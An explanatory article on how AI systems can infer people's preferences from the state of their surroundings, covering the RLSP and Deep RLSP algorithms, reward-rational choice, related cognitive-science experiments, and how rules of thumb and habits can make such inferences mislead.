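# Inferring human goals from environments shaped by rules of thumb

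## What can a room reveal about the people who arranged it?

In artificial intelligence research, learning preferences from the state of the world means having a machine infer what people want from how they have left their surroundings. Most preference learning relies on people stating a goal, demonstrating a task or choosing the better of two options. But a room where people have lived also holds evidence of what they want, even when nobody is in it. AI researchers began using this evidence in 2019 because people who give a machine a task tend to forget to mention the many things that should stay as they are.

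*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) introduces the idea with an example in which Alice tells her household robot to go to a purple door. A vase she hasn't mentioned stands on the shortest path, and a robot that optimises only the stated task will knock it over. But Alice has been moving around this room for some time and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now, and if she wanted it broken, she would certainly have done so. The most likely explanation is that she wants it intact. The room doesn't reveal how she feels about the carpets, because it would look the same whatever she thought of them.

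The state of a room is informative when it took effort to produce. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, give the example of a visitor who finds an elaborate house of cards in a room and steps carefully, even without having seen one before. Evolution cannot have supplied this caution either, since hunter-gatherers did not come across giant houses of cards. The visitor sees that somebody has gone to great trouble and concludes that the builder cared about the result. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, observe that apples do not get into a basket by themselves, so a basket of apples beside a tree is good evidence that someone wants apples picked. Dust settles on a vase under almost any preferences its owner might have, so an observer learns next to nothing from it. Shah and Krasheninnikov openly state the assumption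 behind all these examples, which is that the world looks as it does as a result of people "having acted to optimize their preferences".

### From a vase to a formula

A *state* is the condition of an environment at one moment, such as the vase upright, Alice by the window and two apples in the basket. An *action* is anything a person can do that may change the state, such as taking a step or picking an apple. A *policy* gives the probability that a person takes each action in each state; Alice's policy might have her walk round the vase 99 times in 100. A *reward function* gives every state a number for how much a person wants it, say one point for each apple in the basket and minus ten for a broken vase. It represents a goal formally, and Alice need not have the numbers in her head. Shah and colleagues write it as r(s) = θ · f(s), where f(s) lists features of the state s (apples in the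 basket, broken vases) and θ holds the weight Alice puts on each. Learning what she wants then means estimating θ.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) summarises IRL methods as looking for a reward function under which the observed behaviour is approximately optimal. If Alice takes the long way round the vase every morning, a penalty on broken vases explains the detour. Inference from a state is the same problem with less evidence, since the observer sees only the final state and many different pasts could have led to it. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), the algorithm of Shah and colleagues, weighs those possible pasts against each other. The same difficulty arises when inferring physical events. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026), which reconstructs recent contact between people and objects, describes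 inference about the past from ordinary colour images as "structurally underdetermined", and adds heat and ultraviolet traces to narrow the possibilities.

When the evidence leaves so much open, conclusions depend more on assumptions. The most important of these is the *human model*, an inference method's assumption about how a person's goals lead to actions. Every method needs one. If Alice reliably did the opposite of what she wanted, an unbroken vase would show that she wanted it smashed. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, use engineering terms to distinguish a forward model, which predicts what people will do from their beliefs and goals, from an inverse model, which infers their beliefs and goals from what they did. The human model is the forward model that the inverse model contains.

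The usual choice is the *noisy-optimal model*, also called Boltzmann rationality after a distribution from physics. It allows for mistakes but makes better actions exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s. The sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions a′ and makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses actions with higher expected reward. Suppose Alice can take two routes and one is worth a single point more. With β = 0 she picks at random, so she takes the better route half the time. With β = 1 she takes it 73% of the time, with β = 5 more than 99%, and as β grows without limit she becomes a perfect optimiser. A larger gap in reward also makes her more likely to take the better route. At β = 1 she takes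 it about 52% of the time when the gap is a tenth of a point, and more than 99% of the time when the gap is five points. Some researchers instead use a temperature τ, equal to 1/β, so a low temperature means few mistakes.

### What people infer from crumbs and blocks

People often draw conclusions of this kind about each other, and psychologists have tested whether similar mathematics describes how they do it. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022), 40 participants looked at 23 pictures of a small room, drawn as a seven-by-seven grid. Each picture showed possible goals in three corners, up to three doors, and a small pile of cookie crumbs left on the floor by an unseen visitor. In some pictures, walls blocked the way. Participants used sliders to rate how likely it was that the visitor had been heading for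 each goal and, if there was more than one door, had come in through each one.

Lopez-Brau and colleagues proposed that people answer by reconstructing the event. They imagine the paths that the visitor might have taken and consider which of these would have left crumbs in that spot. In symbols, the probability of a scene s, given that the visitor entered by door d and went for goal g, is

p(s | d, g) = Σ p(s | t) · p(t | d, g)

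where the sum runs over all possible paths t. The term p(t | d, g) is a human model, built with the softmax rule above, under which efficient paths are likely and wasteful ones rare. The term p(s | t) covers how actions leave traces. Crumbs can fall with equal chance at any point of a path, so a path of five steps that crosses the pile gets a factor of 1/5, a path of twelve steps gets 1/12, and a path that misses the pile gets zero. Bayes' rule then turns the calculation round. It multiplies each result by the prior probability of that door and goal, and rescales, to give the probability of each door and goal in the light of the crumbs.

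The model's answers correlated with the average human judgment at r = 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and its uncertainty was high in much the same cases as the participants'. A statistical model that used only surface cues, such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal, reached 0.49, although Lopez-Brau and colleagues had trained it on people's own answers. The main model's correlation was still 0.91 when another 160 people also learned which goals or doors the visitor had chosen on nine earlier occasions. In a further experiment, 40 people drew the path they thought the visitor had taken. The goals and doors in these drawings correlated with the original group's slider judgments at r = 0.89, which is fairly direct support for the idea that people reconstruct events. However, the drawn paths were more often roundabout than the model's. The model's correlation with human judgments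 was lowest, at 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.91), for pictures with two piles of crumbs, where participants judged whether one person or two had been in the room.

All of this assumes a visitor who hardly ever wastes a step. The researchers set the temperature at 0.15, or a β of about 6.7, and subtracted one point per step. If later rewards are not discounted, a move that wastes one step is roughly 800 times less likely than an efficient one. In an earlier manuscript of the paper, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger wrote that their model assumes agents who act "rationally and efficiently under perfect knowledge".

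The experiments also do not test the assumption that people act efficiently. Nobody walked through these rooms; the experimenters placed the crumbs themselves. To rule out aimless wandering, they told participants that the visitor would go directly to one of the three goals. The high correlations therefore show that observers reason as if other people act efficiently, at least when told so, but they are not evidence of how people behave in real kitchens. The rival surface-cue account does not address this either, because it concerns only the shortcuts that the observer might take, not the visitor's.

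Later studies use richer scenes but keep the same assumption. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a task in which someone is spelling a word with six letter blocks when an interruption, such as a fire alarm, forces them to leave the room. Observers see the blocks left behind and infer which word the person had in mind and which blocks they had touched. A softmax model predicted the judgments of 200 participants well across this task and two others set in grids. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), Aalap Shah (not the Rohin Shah of the vase), Saeed and colleagues showed 60 people arrangements of toy blocks. In some trials, participants saw the arrangement before and after and judged which first move the builder had made. In others, they saw the move and judged which arrangement the builder was aiming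 for. The model makes a plan exponentially less likely as its physical effort rises. Its predictions correlated with the judgments at r = 0.88, significantly better than those of rival models that measured only the geometric distance between arrangements.

Outside such tasks, human observers seem to work with a broader idea of other people. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024), a review, divides the ability into detecting that someone was there, reconstructing what they did and explaining why. Order suggests that a person has been at work, but so do flaws. In visual search tasks, people find block towers with small, humanlike errors faster than perfectly aligned ones. *The Signature of All Things* (Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger, 2020) reports that four- to six-year-olds could tell what a searcher knew by matching the pattern of drawers left open in a chest to the searcher's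 state of mind. Observers also suspect copying when two designs share the same pointless detour, since two people who independently want a good design may well arrive at the same efficient one. In these cases people treat a departure from the optimum as a clue to its cause, whereas the noisy-optimal model would treat it as chance.

### Rules of thumb, slips and biases

Psychologists have proposed many causes for such departures. Ho and Griffiths write that the assumption that people are rational "turns out to be false". In the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that a theory of choice should start from what real decision makers can manage. *Bounded rationality* is decision making limited by time, information and computing power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* applies the term to a wide range of accounts of effective behaviour that drop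 the assumption of perfect rationality. For example, a house buyer cannot inspect and compare every house that is or will be on the market, but she can set a maximum price and a minimum size and take the first house that meets both.

She uses a *heuristic*, or rule of thumb, which is a simple decision rule that ignores part of the available information. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, add that heuristics may be conscious or unconscious, and that experiments must determine how well they work. Much depends on the *setting*, the kind of environment, with its regularities, in which a person learned or used the rule. According to the view called *ecological rationality*, a heuristic is not rational or irrational in itself, but good or bad only relative to the structure of that setting (Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues, *Studies in Ecological Rationality*). Simon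 compared mind and environment to the blades of a pair of scissors, since nobody can explain how scissors cut by studying only one blade.

Todd and Gigerenzer, in *Environments That Make Us Smart* (2007), report that 28% of Americans were potential organ donors at the time, against 99.9% of the French. They argue that most people in both countries follow the same rule, which is to stick with the default if there is one. The default was not to donate in most American states and to donate in France. An observer who assumed that people's choices were near-optimal would instead infer from the two registers that the two nations want very different things.

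A heuristic can easily be mistaken for random error or bias, but those terms describe results, whereas a heuristic is a procedure that produces them. Wheeler (2024), in *Supplement to Bounded Rationality*, illustrates error with shots at a target, where a wide scatter around the centre is variance, or random error, and a tight cluster off to one side is bias. Suppose Alice wants her cups near the kettle, at the right-hand end of the kitchen. If a cup occasionally ends up on the wrong shelf, and both the cup and the shelf vary, that is random error. If the cups are regularly too far to the left, that is bias. The heuristic "Put each cup in the first free place from the left" causes that bias in this kitchen, but it would put the cups where she wants them if the kettle were on the left. Even a bias need not be a defect. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that a biased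 mind that ignores information can handle uncertainty more efficiently and robustly than an unbiased one.

The noisy-optimal model allows only random error. Worse mistakes are rarer, and equally bad mistakes are equally likely. But a person who follows a rule of thumb may make the same mistake every time the occasion arises, however bad it is. Alice's vase may be intact because she treasures it. Or she may never have thought about it, and it is intact because she always walks close to the wall, a habit from an earlier house where toys covered the floor. The room looks the same in both cases, so an observer has to decide what to assume about the people who left it that way.

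## How does an algorithm infer preferences from a single state?

RLSP, which Shah and colleagues published in 2019, turns the argument about Alice's vase into a calculation. It computes how probable the observed room would be if Alice had been acting on a given set of reward weights θ, then adjusts θ to maximize that probability. The robot sees the room only once, when somebody switches it on, and the designer has to specify T, the number of steps Alice had been acting there before then.

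The calculation begins with a single possible past, τ, which is a sequence of states and actions that starts in some state s₁ and ends in the observed state s. Its probability is

p(τ | θ) = p(s₁) · Π π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) · D(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where the product Π runs over Alice's T steps. The term p(s₁) is the probability that she started in that state, π is her policy, and D stands for the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to her actions (a vase breaks when somebody walks into it). The robot does not know which past took place, so RLSP adds up all the pasts that end in the observed room:

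p(s | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

The model of the cookie crumbs has the same form, but it compares a handful of goals and doors, whereas RLSP searches through a continuous range of weights. Its estimate is the θ that gives the observed state the highest likelihood:

θ* = argmax ln p(s | θ)

In the experiments, a prior also holds each weight near zero unless the room gives a reason to move it.

Near-optimal action enters this calculation in exactly one place, the policy:

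π(a | s, θ) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

This is the noisy-optimal model with β set to 1, since subtracting V in the exponent is the same as dividing by the sum over all actions. The weights θ determine Q, and through it π, but they don't affect where Alice started or how vases break. Everything RLSP infers about her wishes therefore depends on this model of how she chooses actions. The model is demanding because Q includes expected rewards through the end of the T steps, so it assumes that Alice knows how the room works, plans for the whole period and allows for her own future mistakes. Because β is fixed, a large weight can mean either that she wants something badly or that she is unusually careful in pursuing it.

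The more times Alice has crossed the room, the stronger the evidence from an intact vase that she cares about it. Suppose she can take either of two equally long routes, one of which goes over the vase, and chooses separately for each crossing. If she is indifferent to the vase, it has a 50% chance of surviving one crossing and a 0.1% chance of surviving ten. If she would lose five points by breaking it, the chances are 99.3% and 93.5%. An intact vase after one crossing is therefore only about twice as probable if she cares, but after ten crossings it is more than 900 times as probable.

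Finding the best weights takes many small adjustments, each in the direction that raises the likelihood fastest. This direction, the gradient, is a weighted average over the possible pasts:

∇ ln p(s | θ) = Σ p(τ | s, θ) · ∇ ln p(τ | θ)

Here p(τ | s, θ) is the probability of a past τ, given the observed room s and the current weights θ. The other term is the gradient that IRL would use if the robot had watched that whole past. When actions have deterministic outcomes, this gradient equals the feature counts along the past minus the counts the model predicts if Alice starts in the same place and acts on the current weights. If outcomes are random, a further term corrects for her luck. Suppose the current weights make her indifferent to the vase. The pasts that fit the room contain no broken vase, but the model predicts that she would often break it, so the weight on broken vases drops below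 zero.

RLSP computes the average by dynamic programming, which moves through the time steps and keeps running totals for every state. It therefore doesn't have to list each past separately, but it still needs a complete list of states, which isn't feasible for anything as complex as a real kitchen, though it is for a small grid. Shah and colleagues also tried sampling from the whole range of plausible weights. This was slower and noisier in initial tests, but it could in principle let a robot identify what it is unsure about and ask Alice.

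### Five small rooms

Used alone, the inferred reward usually gives the observed room the highest score, so a robot that maximised it would stand still. Shah and colleagues therefore added it to an incomplete instruction, which they weighted by a tuned factor λ. In five grid worlds, they measured how much of Alice's true reward the robot earned and compared RLSP with three baselines. One robot followed only the instruction. Another was penalised for any deviation from the features of the observed room. The last used *relative reachability*, a penalty for making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing.

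| Room | Instruction only | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, instruction mentions the train | succeeds | only if the penalty is small | only if the penalty is small | succeeds |
| Batteries, instruction omits the train | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
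| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The deviation penalty led the robot to break the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP put a negative weight on broken trains and no weight on the train's position, since the position does not help explain the state of the room. In the apple room, the robot had no instructions. The basket had been empty when Alice started and now held two apples, so RLSP inferred that the robot should pick more. Neither penalty can help here, because both can only discourage change.

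The batteries test whether a method can recognise a side effect Alice wants. The train stops after ten steps without a new battery, and one of the two original batteries is gone. Both penalties count picking up the remaining battery as damage. RLSP inferred that Alice wants the train to run and delivered the battery even when the instruction mentioned only the purple door.

But RLSP also inferred that Alice dislikes batteries, since a wish to get rid of them would explain the missing one almost equally well. It made similar errors in the other rooms. It gave carpets a small positive weight in the vase room, because most routes to Alice's door cross them, and it assigned a small value to carrying an apple in itself. These errors did no harm in rooms where the robot's task resembled what Alice had been doing. But because of them, the successes in the table are evidence that RLSP behaves well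 in those five rooms, and much weaker evidence that it inferred Alice's preferences correctly.

The failure with the far-away vase follows from the likelihood. Alice's shortest route went nowhere near this vase, so it would be intact whether or not she cared about it. RLSP therefore gave it a weight close to zero, and the robot took its own route straight through the vase.

In all these tests, RLSP was given Alice's starting state. A robot usually would not have this information, so Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with every starting state equally likely. Most of the inferred weights shrank. For example, the basket might already have held an apple or two, in which case Alice had picked fewer and presumably cared less about them. The robot still behaved well in the rooms where it had done so before, the false preference for carpets nearly disappeared, and the robot no longer broke the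 far-away vase. Uncertainty helped because it made RLSP account for a wider range of pasts. In some of them, Alice started at the purple door and her shortest route could have gone over the vase, so the intact vase suggests that she avoided it.

### When the assumed past is too long

The number of steps T matters more. If RLSP assumes that Alice has taken only one or two actions, it learns little, because those actions could have served many goals. If it assumes too many, such as 100, it still learns what the robot should avoid but wrongly infers that Alice hardly cares about the apples.

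The vase could have broken at any step, so each additional step is another time Alice avoided breaking it, but it is also another chance to pick apples that she mostly didn't use. The modeled Alice gains reward from each apple in the basket, so if apples matter to her, she keeps picking for as long as she has time. If the weight on apples is large, a basket of only two after 100 steps is almost impossible. That outcome is most likely when the weight is near zero, because she then spends most of her time on other things. The model can't represent the possibility that she was out for most of the day or that two apples were enough, because it assumes that she acts at every step and that each further apple adds the same reward as the last.

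A wrong T also makes inference worse in the battery room. If Alice had 100 steps, she must have waited until the 98th to put the battery in the train, and hardly any reward function would explain that. In the worst cases the robot did about as well as it would have by following the instruction alone, so a wrong T made RLSP useless but not harmful. Shah and colleagues warn that this may not hold outside their grids, because people make long, multi-stage plans, and an observer who sees only part of a plan might infer a bad reward.

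### What the method has to know in advance

Shah and colleagues call two of their assumptions unrealistic: that the robot knows the dynamics of its surroundings, and that someone has specified the right features. Without the dynamics, a robot cannot separate what people did from what happened by itself. If its features distinguish dusty vases from clean ones, but it does not know that dust settles on its own, it will conclude that Alice deliberately made her vase dusty. It could still look for regularities, but these are a poor guide to what people want. For example, most cliffs have no warning signs, and a robot that tried to preserve this pattern might stop people from putting one up.

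The features limit which rewards RLSP can infer. If any function of the state were allowed, the best explanation of a room would be a reward of one for that exact room and zero for everything else. That reward would fit perfectly but contain no information about any other room.

RLSP also assumes a single person with fixed preferences. Lindner and Shah point out that many people shape any realistic environment, and each constrains the others. For example, a shared fridge may not contain what any one flatmate would have chosen. RLSP also cannot detect preferences that the world satisfies without human effort, such as the wish for oxygen in the air.

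Another limit comes from RLSP's mathematical model of the human, which was taken from an IRL method for complete demonstrations, where the person's task ends when the recording does. Applied to a room, the model treats Alice's plans as ending when the robot arrives and the room as her finished work. A robot that arrived the day before she moved house would infer that she likes to live among moving boxes. A model in which she continues to act after the robot arrives would avoid this particular mistake.

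Rohin Shah, the paper's joint first author, advises against using the inferred preferences as a utility function, the quantity a machine tries to maximise. To do better than people have done, a machine would need a good model of their mistakes. Without one, it has to treat the room as roughly what they wanted, and will mostly leave it alone. This conflicts with Alice's reason for giving the robot a task, which is that she wants something to change. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a robot that sees a messy room and cannot infer that its owner would like it clean. Ideally, they write, the robot would notice such conflicts and ask; adding the two rewards together was a simple substitute.

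### Sampling the past

The successor algorithm, Deep RLSP, works without a list of states or handwritten features. It is attractive because observing a state takes no human effort. By contrast, teaching a simulated "cheetah" to run by asking people which of two video clips they prefer takes about 750 comparisons, according to Lindner and Shah.

Instead of adding up all possible pasts, Deep RLSP samples likely ones by simulating backwards from the observed state. It needs two learned models for this. An inverse policy predicts which action the person has just taken, and an inverse dynamics model predicts the state in which they took it. Alternating between the two produces a past of any length. From the earliest state in that past, the algorithm then simulates forwards, using the policy that suits its current estimate of the reward. The gradient is the difference between the features in the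 two simulations:

gradient = average of (features going backwards − features going forwards)

If the current estimate is that the person wants to break a vase, but the vase is intact, the backward simulation contains an intact vase and the forward simulation contains a broken one. The update then raises the estimated value of intact vases and lowers that of broken ones. Learning stops when the two simulations match.

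A neural network learns the features by encoding each state as 30 numbers from which it can reconstruct the original. It trains on an agent moving at random, so this stage needs no human input either. Lindner and Shah did not let the reward be an arbitrary neural network, because a single state contains too little information to rule out the useless solution of rewarding only that state. The simulated person is still noisily optimal, and soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, computes the policy.

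Deep RLSP reproduced the behaviour of RLSP in the grid rooms when it used the original handwritten features. The harder tests used the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which an agent controls the joints of a pendulum, a one-legged hopper or the two-legged cheetah. Lindner and Shah trained an agent on the true reward, then gave Deep RLSP only one, 10 or 50 states from its movements. Each state included the joints' speeds as well as their positions, so it held more information than a photograph would.

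From one state, Deep RLSP learned to make the cheetah run forwards with 35% of the score of the agent trained on the true reward, and backwards with 43%. A much simpler method, which ignored the past and rewarded the cheetah for being in states that resembled the observed one, scored 49% and 93%. A snapshot of a running cheetah apparently contains enough information to learn running without reconstructing how the cheetah got there. On the pendulum, the simple method failed completely. Deep RLSP averaged 303 points out of 1,000, but the standard error over three runs was 299, which implies that one run went well and the other two achieved almost nothing. An established imitation method, which also received the actions, balanced the pendulum perfectly but could not make the cheetah run forwards at all.

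Simulating the past worked for two skills for which nobody had written a reward, balancing on the cheetah's front leg and making long leaps. Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well from a single state, though the cheetah sometimes fell over, while the method based on resemblance produced nothing like it. Leaping required more states. Deep RLSP learned only erratic hops from one state, but matched the leaps relatively closely with 50. A single state is less informative about leaping because a cheetah in mid-air could be doing many things, whereas one moving slowly on its front leg is almost certainly trying to balance. Lindner and Shah judged these results by watching videos because their attempt at a numerical measure was inconclusive.

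Two findings suggest that the method would not extend easily to real homes. First, the simulated pasts were limited to ten steps because errors in the backward models build up, and pasts of up to 30 steps gave worse results. Second, the rewards learned for the two skills led to good behaviour only under weak optimisation. When Lindner and Shah trained new agents to maximise these rewards thoroughly, the cheetah jumped very erratically or fell over and did forward flips. This supports the warning about utility functions in a case where the observed agent was competent.

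The running tests also could not show what happens when the human model is wrong. Soft actor-critic trained the agent that produced the observed states, and Deep RLSP uses the same algorithm to model the person. The observed behaviour therefore came from the kind of near-optimal agent that the method assumes.

### The room as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, place inference from a state in a general framework. They treat every kind of human feedback as a choice c from a set of options C. A *grounding function* ψ translates each option into the behaviour it stands for, so that a reward function r can score it. Someone who switches a robot off, for instance, has chosen "robot stops here" over "robot carries on". The noisy-optimal model then applies to options instead of actions:

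P(c | r, C) = exp(β · E[r(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β · E[r(ψ(c′))])

where E denotes an average and the sum runs over all the options c′ in C. To apply this to a room, Jeon and colleagues let the options be all the states in which people could have left it. The grounding function maps each state to all the pasts that end there, with equal weight. If a carpet is pristine although it lies on the way to somewhere useful, people have in effect chosen a room with a pristine carpet over one with a worn carpet.

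This can give different results from RLSP. RLSP adds up the probabilities of the pasts that lead to a state, so a state is likely if even one good past leads to it. Reward-rational choice averages the pasts' rewards before taking the exponential, so bad pasts count against a state even if nobody would have taken them. Suppose that two pasts, worth six points and zero, lead to a tidy room, and one past, worth four points, leads to an untidy room. With β = 1 and no chance events, RLSP's formula gives the tidy room a probability of 88%. The averaged version gives it 27%, because the tidy room's average is only three points. RLSP describes a person who chooses each step, while the averaged version describes one who chooses the final room but reaches it by a random route. RLSP's description seems more natural for someone who arranges a kitchen with any care.

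The framework lets a robot combine different kinds of evidence. If they are independent given the reward, the robot can multiply the likelihood of the room by that of a demonstration or a correction, with a separate β for each. But nobody observes the set of options the person chose from, so the robot can be wrong about it. If Alice keeps her glasses on the draining board because the cupboard is locked, a robot that thinks the cupboard was an option will infer that she prefers the draining board. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found that some errors about the options make no difference on average, while in the most extreme case the robot takes the person's choice for the worst one available and learns the opposite of the true reward.

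### What followed

The general framework has stayed in use longer than its application to rooms. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses it to formalise six kinds of feedback, none of which is the state of the environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to several kinds, including demonstrations, comparisons and switching a robot off. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) lists the initial state among the sources that researchers have explored only "in isolation".

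In cognitive science, Chandra and colleagues found a way to reconstruct pasts with far less computation. The crumb model had simulated more than 300,000 paths for each goal, most of which never passed through the observed state. Their algorithm reaches comparable accuracy with ten. It adapts a method from computer graphics, where programs trace rays of light backwards from the camera because most rays that leave a lamp never reach the camera. The algorithm extends paths backwards from the observed state, sampling likely predecessors more often and correcting the estimate for this bias. It uses a weighted coin toss at each step to determine whether to go further back, so the length of the past, the setting that caused the trouble with the apples, no longer has to be fixed. However, the algorithm chooses among a few possible goals and does not estimate weights on many features.

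Household robotics systems mostly infer preferences without reconstructing the past actions that produced a state. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) asked 72 online workers to put away six sets of objects each, in environments such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. Their system receives a partly filled environment and earlier arrangements by the same person. A language model summarises the person's preferences, allowing for objects that have several acceptable places, and decides where the remaining objects should go. The system reproduced people's own arrangements better than rival systems, and 108 other people ranked it among the top two in all three categories of environment. In *OMAR*, Kreis, Menon and colleagues (2026) also use a language model, which infers how someone has organised a shelf from the objects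 on it and ranks places for a new object.

These systems can handle objects and rooms that no designer has listed, which neither version of RLSP could do. But they have no reward function or explicit model of how people act, so they predict where an object would go without establishing why anyone would want it there. Real arrangements are also less orderly than the artificial ones that researchers often use. Ramachandruni and Chernova found that each person's fridge arrangements varied more from one occasion to the next than arrangements that followed fixed instructions such as "put produce on the middle shelf". *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) found that existing models struggle when a partly arranged room contains errors. To recognise an error, a system needs some model of how people come to misplace things.

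## What goes wrong when the arrangement came from a simple rule?

A robot can easily mistake a rule for a preference, as an invented example shows. Alice's kitchen has four cupboards with room to spare, and one is nearer to the dishwasher than the others. A robot finds all six of her mugs in that cupboard and compares two explanations. The first is that she wants the mugs there, so each mug in that cupboard is worth one point to her and a mug anywhere else is worth nothing. The second is that she does not care where they go.

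If she wants them there, the noisy-optimal model with β = 2 gives each mug the following chance of landing in the nearest cupboard:

exp(2) / (exp(2) + 3) = 0.711

The 3 stands for the other three cupboards, each worth zero points and contributing exp(0) = 1. If Alice does not care, all four cupboards are equally likely and the chance is 0.25. The robot treats each mug as a separate choice and multiplies the probabilities. The probability of six mugs in the nearest cupboard is 0.711⁶ = 0.129 if Alice wants them there and 0.25⁶ = 0.00024 if she does not care, a ratio of about 530 to 1. A robot that began with even odds would now be 99.8% sure that Alice wants her mugs in this cupboard.

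Now suppose the robot also allows for a rule of thumb. Whatever Alice wants, she may simply put each mug in the nearest cupboard with room, and she manages this with probability 0.9 per mug because she is sometimes distracted. The robot gives even odds to the rule and to noisy-optimal choice. The two probabilities become

wants them there: 0.5 × 0.129 + 0.5 × 0.531 = 0.330

does not care: 0.5 × 0.00024 + 0.5 × 0.531 = 0.266

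and the ratio falls to about 1.24 to 1. The robot is now only 55% sure that Alice wants the mugs where they are. It has still learned something, since it is 89% sure that she follows the rule, but the rule would put the mugs in the same place whatever she wanted.

This result does not depend much on the particular numbers. If the robot gives the rule a prior chance of only 1%, the ratio is 24 to 1, still far below 530 to 1. If the rule works no more reliably than the wish, at 0.711 per mug, and the robot gives the rule even odds, the ratio is 2 to 1. With twelve mugs in the cupboard, the noisy-optimal ratio rises to about 281,000 to 1, while the ratio that allows for the rule drops to 1.06 to 1, because each additional mug fits the rule better than the wish. RLSP would infer the wish as confidently as the first robot, because its likelihood models Alice's choices only with the noisy-optimal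 policy.

### When the dishwasher moves

A defender of the noisy-optimal model can reply that the robot left the effort of carrying mugs across a kitchen out of the reward. Someone who doesn't care where the mugs end up but dislikes walking will rightly choose the nearest cupboard. If using any other cupboard lowers her reward by one point because of the extra effort, the chance per mug is again 0.711, without any rule of thumb. The crumb model already accounts for effort by subtracting one point for each step the visitor takes. RLSP does not, because Shah and colleagues define its reward to depend on the state and not on the action.

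The reply is partly right. A robot that includes effort no longer has to conclude that Alice is attached to one cupboard, and it would put the mugs somewhere sensible in a friend's kitchen. But two possible goals now explain her own kitchen equally well. To separate them, suppose a plumber moves the dishwasher to the other end of the room, so that a different cupboard is nearest. Over the next day, Alice uses, washes and puts away all six mugs. The table gives the probability of three observations under each explanation. It also includes a new explanation, the habit of putting mugs where they have always gone, which also works 90% of the time.

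| Explanation | Before the move, all by the dishwasher | After the move, all in the old cupboard | After the move, all in the cupboard now nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants mugs in the old cupboard | 13% | 13% | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Dislikes walking | 13% | 1 in 1.3 million | 13% |
| Rule: nearest cupboard with room | 53% | 1 in 729 million | 53% |
| Habit: where mugs have always gone | 53% | 53% | 1 in 729 million |
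| Does not care, chooses at random | 1 in 4,096 | 1 in 4,096 | 1 in 4,096 |

If the mugs go back to the old cupboard, a dislike of walking cannot explain it. The defender has to return to the idea that Alice wants them there, and a robot that considers only the two goals will favour that idea by more than 160,000 to 1. But the habit also explains why the mugs are there. Alice may have learned it when it saved her steps and kept it after it no longer did, and she might be glad if somebody moved the mugs for her.

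The defender can add another term to the reward, such as a penalty for the effort of thinking about where things go or for opening the wrong cupboard first. Alice may well want to avoid these things, but the robot would be adding the term only after seeing mugs in places its earlier reward could not explain. If it adds a term each time this happens, it can make the reward fit any kitchen.

If the mugs move with the dishwasher instead, the robot can eliminate the wish for the old cupboard, which leaves a dislike of walking and the nearest-cupboard rule. In both cases, the move eliminates one goal and one rule and leaves one of each. The odds in the table are about 4 to 1 for the remaining rule, but only because the example assumes that rules are more reliable than wishes. If β were 3.3 instead of 2, the odds would be even.

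### Rows of vegetables and piles of paper

Beyond the invented kitchen examples, researchers have documented at least four ways an arrangement can mislead an observer. The observer may mistake a by-product for a goal, an effect of the available options for a preference, a default for a decision, or a collective outcome for a shared wish. None of the studies below ran an inference algorithm, so the conclusions given for a noisy-optimal observer come from the model's formula, not from a test.

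RLSP treated by-products as goals when it gave weight to carpets and to apples being carried. People leave many more by-products than the simulated Alice does, and they often arrange them on purpose. *The Intelligent Use of Space* (Kirsh, 1995) draws on videos of people cooking, packing and assembling things, and on everyday observation in supermarkets and workshops. One cook cut tomatoes, mushrooms and peppers into thin slices and laid them out in tidy rows of different lengths. She then fetched a large oval platter she had never used before and arranged the slices around its edge.

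An observer who saw only the worktop halfway through the preparation would conclude that the cook likes sliced vegetables in rows. Her later actions and her answers to questions showed that she wanted an even, attractive ring of vegetables on the platter, without running out of tomatoes partway round. The rows helped her keep track of how much of each vegetable was left, because people judge length more easily and reliably than area or volume. This meant she didn't have to count the slices or measure the platter.

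The noisy-optimal model would miss this because the person in it knows what every action is worth without having to work it out or remember it. Kirsh distinguishes physical arrangements, which bring a task closer to completion, from purely informational ones. He defines a purely informational arrangement as one that could be replaced, with no loss, by asking an imaginary oracle that instantly answers any question that has an answer. The person in the model in effect has such an oracle, so rows of vegetables are no use to her. If rows appear regularly, the model can explain them only by giving them a reward of their own.

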